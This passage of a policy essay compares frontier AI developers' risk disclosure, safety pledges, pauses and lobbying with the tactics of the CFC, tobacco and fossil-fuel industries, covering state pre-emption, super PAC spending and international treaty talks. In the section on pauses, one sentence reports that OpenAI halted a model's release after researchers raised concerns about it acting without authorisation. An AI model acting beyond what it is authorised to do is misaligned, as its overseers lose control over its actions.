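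Developers have reasons to be cautious about disclosure. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop summary, warns that anyone who discloses a danger before fixing it may face lawsuits, and so has strong reasons to suppress the information. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, argued in a May 2026 issue brief that sharing information about risks and reporting incidents are different tools, and that a mechanism conflating them may be too broad to act on. Both points are reasonable, but they come partly from people who would have to do the reporting, and neither explains why a developer should decide for itself which government to tell.

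### Four ways to manage information about risk

Ezell and Bucknall use the history of tobacco, pharmaceuticals and chemicals to classify how companies can obstruct risk assessment in *Harmful Information Management Practices in Frontier AI Development*. Companies can influence which research is done, control who sees the results, shape how far people trust the evidence, or avoid acknowledging a risk. Ezell and Bucknall write that AI firms "may have incentives" to conceal or distort information, which is a weaker claim than saying that firms have done so. The evidence varies from one practice to another.

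| Practice | Earlier campaigns | Possible AI example | Strength of the AI evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influencing research | The CFC producers' panel chose which projects to fund | California receives only the internal risk assessments that developers choose to carry out | Shows an opportunity, not a use of it |
| Controlling who sees results | The GCC's committee cut five pages from its science paper | Google disclosed Gemini's attacks after a newspaper asked | Fairly strong on the delay, weak on the motive |
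| Shaping trust in evidence | The GCC attacked Ben Santer | Meta reportedly entered a specially tuned model in a public benchmark | Moderate, from press reports |
| Avoiding acknowledgement | DuPont's chairman denied that anyone could measure CFCs' effect on ozone | A developer could read "serious incident" narrowly | Weak |

LawAI points out that a developer can limit what California learns by assessing its internal risks less thoroughly. Money can also influence research less directly. In *Smokescreen*, Hiscott (2025) cites a 2020 study of a handful of prestigious universities in which 88% of AI faculty had at some point worked for large technology companies or received funding from them. She also cites studies in other industries that link company funding with findings that favour the company. Industry funding does not always have this effect, since the CFC panel paid for several results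 that hurt its sponsors.

Hiscott also describes the benchmark case, in which Meta may have submitted a different version of its model from the one it released. This would make the released model look better than it was. If so, Meta misled people about its model's quality rather than its danger. The case still matters for safety because governments rely on the same kind of test result to judge whether a model is dangerous.

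The fourth practice does not describe the leading developers well, at least on catastrophic risk, because Anthropic and OpenAI acknowledge that risk in their own essays. It may better describe how they treat more ordinary harms.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), a study commissioned by the California government, makes a similar comparison. It says that energy companies stressed uncertainty in public although their own evidence on warming was "conclusive". That word is too strong for the utilities' and the GCC's papers, but the report's comparison is mainly with oil companies. The report concludes that third-party assessments could have rewarded the energy companies that behaved responsibly. The same reasoning applies to AI, where a company that reports its own incidents currently attracts more bad publicity than one that does not look for them.

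### Pledges and pauses

In 1975, DuPont promised to stop making CFCs if they proved harmful, but it did not specify how much harm would count or who would judge it. Governments later asked AI developers for more specific commitments. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* recommends that a company set risk thresholds in advance, commit to particular safeguards at each one, and be prepared to pause if the safeguards are not ready.

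In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety commitments, and removed its promise to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that month that Anthropic would no longer pause for that reason if it did not have a significant lead over its competitors.

DuPont never withdrew its pledge, refused to act on it when three senators asked, and then honoured it three weeks later. Anthropic changed its promise openly, so anyone who read the new policy knew the old promise no longer applied. However, the new condition is hard for outsiders to check because it depends on how far ahead Anthropic judges itself to be.

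The reason for the change also has a precedent in the argument by American CFC producers that a ban in one country would only shift sales to foreign rivals. The argument is stronger for AI if a rival that overtakes a cautious developer might build something more dangerous. DuPont's critics could test its version of the argument by seeing whether it would accept an international limit, which it did in 1986.

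Anthropic and OpenAI have since paused work without any public pledge requiring them to. In September 2026 OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models to work on safety and security, which it said came "at a real competitive cost". It also halted the release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its researchers raised concerns about the model acting without authorisation.

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage of building a model. He said no incident had caused the delay, and Anthropic would extend it if security and alignment had not improved enough by January. The company had moved dozens of technical staff from building models to safety and related work, and was moving more than 100 others, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期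 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), a Japanese report. Anthropic will also wait 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier before using that model for research on making later models more capable.

Outsiders can check very little of this. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see when pretraining starts. Safety research is exempt from the 14-day rule, and Anthropic decides what counts as safety research. The 14 days are also at most about a quarter of the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require of every developer. A company acting alone would lose more from a long wait than one whose rivals had to wait too, so the difference is not hypocrisy, but it means Anthropic has not tried a wait as long as the one it recommends.

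The same commentary supplies the best evidence that the delay is real. It reports that Anthropic had already told investors, in a prospectus filed on 26 October, that it had put off pretraining a new model for more than a month. A company risks legal liability if it makes a false statement in a prospectus, a risk DuPont did not face when it bought newspaper advertisements. For this reason the commentator, who distrusts Anthropic, accepts that the company postponed something.

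OpenAI and Anthropic also made new promises on 30 November. OpenAI wrote that it would "rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control of its future. Amodei wrote that if Anthropic came to believe that it could not build AI safely, "we would stop". Like DuPont, both companies left out what evidence would count and who would judge it. However, Anthropic has begun working with outside evaluators who have access similar to an employee's. They could report that the company was ignoring its own evidence, which nobody was in a position to do at DuPont in 1975, but Anthropic would still decide whether to stop.

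### Whether the warnings are a business strategy

Critics suspect that AI companies benefit from sounding alarmed. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, an article for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, argues that AI companies have replaced the tobacco industry's method of calling for more research with talk of future catastrophes. In Kayser-Bril's view, this talk makes discrimination, deepfakes and other present harms look minor, and suggests that only the makers of such powerful systems can control them.

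His main evidence is timing. In March 2023, executives including Elon Musk called for a moratorium on new language models, and none of them observed it. At the time, European politicians were negotiating the AI Act, which mostly addressed present harms. In September the president of the European Commission repeated an industry warning about extinction and praised the voluntary rules that AI companies had drawn up in the United States. She later pushed to weaken the Act.

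This sequence fits the theory, but it also fits other explanations. Kayser-Bril attributes the call for a moratorium to one group of executives and the warning about extinction to the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, so the sequence does not show that the second group broke a promise made by the first. Amodei says he thought a slowdown made little sense at the time. Kayser-Bril also thinks it unlikely that the companies planned the strategy together. He suggests that executives noticed the message worked and kept using it. That is plausible, but executives giving a sincere warning would do the same.

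His article contains a stronger point about ordinary harms. In a court case in early 2026 over whether their products were addictive, experts from Meta and YouTube argued, as the tobacco industry once did, that the evidence was too weak to blame the companies. A technology company can therefore dispute evidence of harm it may already be causing while the industry warns about future harm, and a regulator who listened only to the warnings would miss this.

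Hiscott offers a related explanation, which she calls cynical. By stressing how dangerous and difficult AI is, company leaders present themselves as the only people who can manage it, and governments may then let them help supervise themselves. A company that warned loudly about AI's dangers but accepted only rules it had written would be evidence for this explanation.

A company's warnings about AI risk are weak evidence of whether it is sincere, because a calculating company would issue them too. Actions that lose a company money are stronger evidence. Suppose an observer thinks a company is equally likely to be sincere or calculating, and that a sincere company would postpone a model 60% of the time and a calculating one 20% of the time. After a postponement, the chance that the company is sincere rises from 50% to 0.6 ÷ (0.6 + 0.2), or 75%. If postponing loses the company almost no money,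 a calculating company might do it 50% of the time, and the chance rises only to about 55%.

Amodei calls a six-week pause "very substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic's lead were three months, the delay would use up about half of it. *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (UA.News, 2026) reports that Anthropic's smaller-scale research continued, which will make up some of the lost time. Tech Trenches adds that Anthropic released new models on 22 September and 9 November, so it postponed future products rather than current sales.

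Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the delay announcement, when the company had been listed for 11 days. The rise makes it harder to argue that the delay was expensive, but it does not show that investors liked the delay. An index provider was adding the stock to its indexes that day, which forced some funds to buy it, and the price was also recovering from a fall the week before.

Other evidence that the companies' warnings are sincere comes from people with less to gain. Lifland, who does not work for a developer, wants a pause as soon as possible and thinks that Amodei underestimates the problem. *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, left the industry in September 2026 and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". If executives had invented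 the danger to impress regulators, their staff would be unlikely to resign over it. Coxon's accusation still damages the companies, because it implies that they believe their warnings and carry on regardless.

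## What AI companies lobby for, compared with the three campaigns

A company can warn about AI in public while paying lobbyists to block rules on it. As of early December 2026, trade groups, investors and some AI companies have fought American state laws on AI, while Anthropic and its chief executive have funded election campaigns for stricter rules. Several developers say they want international cooperation, but governments have not yet offered them a binding treaty to accept or refuse.

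### State laws and federal pre-emption

The main American dispute is about pre-emption, where a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, and he barred states with "onerous" laws from some federal broadband money, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

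The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, estimated in November 2025 that pre-empting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue that its economist expected from faster use of AI. The total depends on the CCIA's own assumptions about how much state laws slow companies down and how much AI raises productivity. As a budget estimate, it also leaves out any harm that the state laws prevent, just as the economists who estimated the cost of the Kyoto limits for the oil industry left out the benefits.

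Companies have also fought state AI laws. The CCIA asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI law in May 2026, but he signed it. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and the Justice Department both sued over Colorado's AI Act. Before any court had ruled, Colorado replaced the act with a weaker law based on notifying people. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) quotes the campaign group EPIC as saying that the new version removes "many important safety and testing requirements". The timing is consistent with the lawsuits having worked, but Colorado's legislators may have had other reasons to change the law.

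CFC producers also opposed state bans in 1975, the year Oregon banned CFC sprays. A federal law barring states from regulating CFCs would have prevented that ban.

A single national standard has advantages, since a developer trains one model and sells it in every state. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) describes a panel on 1 December at which Matt Schruers, the CCIA's president, pointed to state laws that require age checks while restricting the personal information needed to carry them out. He said that such conflicts are hardest on small businesses. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, objected to a proposed three-year block on state rules because "three years is a lifetime in AI".

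An industry's response to a strict national law can help show whether it wants consistent rules or just fewer of them. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in Congress in July 2026, may soon be such a test. It would require the largest developers to publish information about their models, plan for severe risks, report safety incidents and submit to independent review. As introduced, it would have stopped states from adding obligations in these areas. On 19 November Lori Trahan, one of its two lead authors, proposed making it a "floor" instead. If the federal law gave developers 72 hours to report an incident, for example, a state could require a report within 24 hours but could not allow a week.

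The Democrats won both houses of Congress that month, so the stricter version has a better chance than it had in July. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Trahan's Republican co-author had not yet agreed to the changes. People may disagree less about the bill's contents than about its effect on the states. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that Representative Sam Liccardo, whose district covers much of Silicon Valley, said large developers and safety advocates both already supported disclosure and outside audits.

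### Lobbyists and election money

In *Generative Influence*, a report for the campaign group Public Citizen, Tanglis and O'Grady (2026) counted 3,570 federal lobbyists who worked on AI in 2025. That was 26% of all federal lobbyists, up from 11% in 2022. Companies and their trade groups accounted for 82% of the hirings. The US Chamber of Commerce hired the most (91), followed by Microsoft (63) and Meta (55). Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was among the seven largest clients.

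Tanglis and O'Grady conclude that this surge has "effectively throttled" federal regulation, but their method can't show that. They counted any lobbyist whose disclosure forms mentioned AI, data centres or autonomous vehicles at least once in a year. The forms list the subject of the lobbying but not the client's position, so a lobbyist who asked for stricter audits would count the same as one who opposed them.

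Election spending shows more clearly what the money was for. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that two networks of super PACs, political committees that can spend unlimited sums if they do not coordinate with candidates, took opposite sides in the 2026 midterm elections.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light federal regulation | Stricter regulation |
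| Backers include | Marc Andreessen, an investor; Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president | Anthropic; Dario Amodei, its chief executive |
| Spending | At least $54 million | Over $63 million |
| Candidates elected | 41 of 48, with two races not yet called | 10 of 17 |
| Spending on Alex Bores's primary | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |

Leading the Future's candidates won more often (85% against 59%), but many of them were running in safe seats. Sledge analysed federal election records up to late October for *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026) and found that only 5% of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of his work, *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026).

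Both networks spent heavily on a Democratic primary in New York. One of the candidates was Alex Bores, a state legislator who had written the state's AI safety law. He lost in June, although his supporters outspent Leading the Future by almost two to one, so the result is poor evidence that the industry's money defeated him. Other legislators may still have concluded from the race that writing such a law could bring an $8 million campaign against them.

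The primary also hurt Leading the Future. OpenAI employees protested, and Brockman, who had already given $25 million, withdrew a promise of another $25 million. The group had spent millions against the author of one of the few American laws on frontier AI. Brockman's donation does not strictly contradict the essay in which he and Sam Altman proposed limits on AI on 30 November, because he could support those limits and still oppose a state law.

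Bot Mutiny adds that Leading the Future routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, and that a watchdog alleges this broke disclosure rules. If the allegation is right, the group acted much like Citizens for Sensible Control of Acid Rain, whose name hid its coal and electricity backers. Leading the Future did not answer Sledge's request for comment.

Together the two networks spent at least $117 million, about nine times the cost of the 1997 publicity campaign against the Kyoto Protocol, before adjusting for inflation. More than half came from the side that wanted stricter rules, which has no parallel in the record of the CFC producers, the utilities or the Global Climate Coalition (GCC).

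Opponents of a law still have the easier task. Leading the Future's spokesman pointed out that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate. The Democrats will have 56 seats, so they will need at least four Republicans. A lobby can stop any bill by keeping 41 senators opposed.

### The European Union and a study of 100 news articles

*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) lists 27 patterns of corporate capture, a process by which public bodies come to act for companies instead of the public. It then applies the list to 100 news articles published between 2023 and 2025, around the final negotiations over the European Union's AI Act and the international AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. It identifies 249 cases that fit a pattern, or about 2.5 per article.

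The two most common types were attempts to control the public argument, especially by claiming that regulation stifles innovation, and violations or disputed interpretations of antitrust, privacy, copyright and labour law. Much of the second type has little to do with controls on dangerous AI. Birhane and colleagues also describe governments' part in the process, citing the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, who moved from calling for "simplification" of rules to openly advocating deregulation in October 2025.

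The study is useful as a catalogue, since a reader can check whether each pattern occurs at all. But its counts do not show how common each tactic is, because journalists see some tactics much more often than others. Suppose companies make 10 public speeches and hold 200 private meetings with officials, and newspapers report half of the speeches and one meeting in 50. The articles would then contain five speeches and four meetings, even though meetings were 20 times as frequent.

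The choice of events creates a similar problem, because companies lobby hardest, and reporters write most about lobbying, when governments are negotiating a law or holding a summit. A sample from those weeks cannot show what companies do the rest of the year, and without articles about another industry it cannot show whether AI companies behave unusually.

The study also doesn't measure whether lobbying succeeded. Companies complained of red tape during the AI Act negotiations, and the EU passed the Act anyway. Von der Leyen later changed direction in a way that fits what companies wanted, but she may also have been worried about Europe's economy. The University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight* reports that the researchers "cannot draw a causal relationship" between attempts at capture and citizens' loss of influence. News articles rarely contain evidence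 as direct as the official instruction on Atochem's letterhead.

### What companies have asked for internationally

*Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes how AI companies used to argue that governments should act quickly on AI but not slow its development. Amodei broke with this position in September when he called for a slowdown. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, backed the idea but did not help work out the details.

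On 23 September Altman and Amodei briefed the UN Security Council. According to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), Altman asked for common standards for measuring what AI models can do, fast reporting of incidents and secure channels for sharing information about new threats. Amodei proposed narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also wanted systems that would let states evaluate frontier models and verify what others were doing.

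Altman's list would fit a framework convention. The GCC supported one in 1992, so support for cooperation is weak evidence that a company would accept a limit. Amodei's request for verification goes further, because governments would need a way to check compliance before they could agree on a limit.

Six days after the briefing, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. The accord is voluntary, and The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* describes it as mainly self-regulation. The signatories disagree about whether AI development should slow down, so they were unlikely to agree to a limit on it. The GCC had also preferred voluntary measures.

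The American government has been more hostile to international controls than some AI companies have. Trump has said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Similarly, in 1987 some Reagan officials tried to weaken the American position on ozone after the CFC industry had accepted international limits.

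### Whether governments are negotiating a binding limit

By early December 2026, none of the main international talks had produced a draft treaty limiting frontier AI. In September, Singapore proposed a UN framework convention on AI safety. Its foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, thought it was too late to ask for a pause but that new institutions could still set safeguards and standards (Garekar 2026, *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*).

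On 23 November the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, closed a summit in Barbados by asking governments to develop within a year a framework for managing AI risks. Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit* notes that the summit's declaration is a political appeal, not an agreement, and reports finding no evidence of commitments from Washington or Beijing. The UN General Assembly planned an informal meeting on AI for 15 December, ahead of a global dialogue in May 2027, according to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*.

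The United States and China agreed in September to hold their own talks, called the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". According to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*, Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said the aims were to prevent misunderstandings, share ways of testing advanced models, keep human judgement in control and let each side alert the other to serious incidents. None of these limits what companies may build. After Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA notes that no written statement from the talks included this.

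Governments have come closest to binding rules on autonomous weapons, which they have discussed at the UN for over a decade. In November they extended the talks to 2028 without committing to such rules. Activists blamed Russia and the United States, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026).

Frontier AI companies therefore can't yet have delayed an international limit in the way European CFC producers did at Vienna. Governments also disagree about what makes AI dangerous. In Goldberg's *The Evolution of AI Diplomacy at the UN*, Renata Dwan of the UN Foundation discusses why countries in the Global South see the risks differently from the few countries that build the most advanced systems. These differences would slow a treaty even without lobbying.

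### Whether rivals abroad would comply

Companies that oppose limits on AI often argue that Chinese developers would ignore the limits. American CFC producers and the GCC made the same argument about other countries, but it may be stronger for AI. A country with 5% of world CFC production that stayed out of the Montreal Protocol could cause roughly 5% of the damage, whereas a single developer outside an AI treaty could cause a disaster on its own.

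Suppose five developers each have a 2% chance a year of causing a serious accident. The chance of at least one accident is about 9.6% a year. If a treaty halves the risk at four of them and the fifth stays out, the chance falls to about 5.9%. But if the fifth takes more risks to try to get ahead, and its own chance of an accident rises to 6%, the total rises to about 9.7%. An incomplete treaty could be well worth having or nearly useless, depending on how the holdout responds.

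A treaty can give holdouts reasons to join, as the Montreal Protocol's trade bans did. In a message to the Barbados summit, President Macron of France proposed a similar incentive for AI companies, which he said should have to accept the principles of the Paris Call for AI Security to gain access to markets. He said that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed the call, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*.

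Advanced chips also give the United States leverage, because American companies design many of the best ones, but Nvidia has lobbied to weaken it. Lau and colleagues report that the Trump administration agreed in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers, after months of lobbying by its chief executive, Jensen Huang. By May 2026 officials had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, though none had shipped. The US government cannot easily argue that China will race ahead regardless while approving the sale of chips that would help China do so.

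Nobody knows whether China would comply with a treaty. Xi told Trump in Shenzhen that their countries should work together to keep AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), which cites China's state news agency. This was only a statement of intent. China stayed out of earlier safety initiatives, but so did the United States, whose president opposes international regulation more openly.

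### The dispute over "evidence-based" policy

Supporters of evidence-based AI policy want governments to show that a risk is real before restricting a technology that could bring large benefits. In 2025 Rishi Bommasani and 19 colleagues argued in *Science* for policies that are based on scientific evidence and that generate more of it. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025), which cites their article, proposes that NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, establish what scientists agree on.

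Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that too high a standard of proof leads governments to systematically neglect some risks. They say the tobacco industry around 1965 and fossil fuel companies around 1985 used the same language to delay regulation. They propose making the search for evidence the first aim of regulation. They list 15 goals for this and find that Brazil, Canada, China, the EU, South Korea, Britain and the United States could all do much more.

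Both camps want governments to collect more evidence, so they disagree mainly about what should happen in the meantime. Hiscott separates rules about process, such as documenting risks and monitoring models after release, from rules about what a company may sell. She compares the first kind to nutrition labels and the second to bans on ingredients. A process rule costs less if the risk turns out to be small, and it produces the evidence a government would need before adopting a ban.

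The case for a stricter rule depends on the size of the risk and on whether the rule would work. Suppose a rule costs $1 billion and could prevent $50 billion of harm. If the rule is certain to work, it is worth having once the chance of harm exceeds 2%. If it has a 20% chance of working, the threshold rises to 10%. Both thresholds are far below the level at which a scientist would call the harm proven, though supporters of evidence-based policy are right that governments should study whether a rule would work.

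The history also shows that not every request for evidence is a delaying tactic. Hiscott quotes S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, who called a demand for scientific proof "always a formula for inaction and delay". Green knew how his own industry had used the demand, but "always" is too strong, because when the US National Academy of Sciences asked for more time on CFCs in 1976, it set a deadline, and the ban on sprays followed.

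### Whether large developers could profit from rules

DuPont expected to earn more from substitutes than it had from CFCs. Frontier AI developers have no such substitute, because a treaty would limit the product they sell, though they could still profit from rules in other ways.

A rule with a fixed cost burdens small companies more. If audits cost every developer $50 million a year, they would take 0.1% of revenue at a company that earns $50 billion and 5% at one that earns $1 billion. An agreement to slow down together could also help the leading companies, since each could spend less on the race without falling behind the others. Similarly, the CFC limits could have raised producers' profits by making CFCs scarce.

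The economist George Stigler argued that, as a rule, regulation "is acquired by the industry" it covers. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) applies his theory to AI, where regulators depend on companies for information and a few companies hold most of the resources. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) makes a similar argument against a central AI regulator. It adds that schools, lawyers, media companies and other groups whose work AI threatens could also use the regulator to protect themselves.

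The bills in Congress do not fit the theory well so far. The FRONTIER Act covers only developers that train models with more than 10^26 calculations, and one of its sponsors says it targets a "handful of companies", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Smaller rivals would escape most of its costs. Large developers could still gain if the act replaced stricter state laws, which is why Trahan's proposed floor matters. Anthropic's support for stricter rules therefore looks less like DuPont's commercial interest in 1988. But Anthropic could still gain from a slowdown that preserved its lead, and its election spending does not rule out that motive.

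### The four tactics compared

| Tactic | In AI | Documented instance |
|---|---|---|
| Paying for research and asking governments to wait | Reversed at some developers | Amodei asked companies to slow down so that safety research could catch up |
| Disputing findings and attacking scientists | Reversed at some developers | Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, warned in November 2026 that people could lose control of superintelligence |
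| Forecasting high costs | Present | The CCIA's estimate that pre-emption would save $600 billion |
| Influencing governments' positions | Present | Nvidia's lobbying for chip sales to China |

The two tactics clearly present in AI lobbying are the two that don't require a company to deny evidence of danger. One of them, influencing governments' positions, has the strongest evidence of delay in the three earlier cases, so companies that admit the risks could still hold back controls. Neither example in the table comes from the developers that have warned most loudly. The CCIA represents the wider technology industry, and Nvidia mainly sells chips.

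The CFC companies had to dispute findings because university and government scientists, including Rowland, Molina and the British team in Antarctica, could publish them without DuPont's permission. AI developers, however, produce most of the evidence about their own models. A company that wants to avoid an awkward finding may not need to dispute it, since it can decide not to run the test or not to release the result.

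AI developers also disagree in public, whereas the CFC industry and the GCC each stayed united for years before any company broke away. Executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX have called for a slowdown, while the heads of Nvidia and Meta want to press ahead. Wang's essay shows disagreement even inside Meta. Officials who hear from all the developers are less likely to mistake one company's interests for the industry's view.

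Public disagreement has limits because rival companies often belong to the same trade associations. OpenAI and Anthropic are both members of the Data Center Coalition, which hired lobbyists to approach the White House about data centres in 2025. The two companies' interests largely coincide on that subject. If a trade association opposed rules that an AI company said it wanted, the company would face the same doubts that BP did when it stayed in the American Petroleum Institute.
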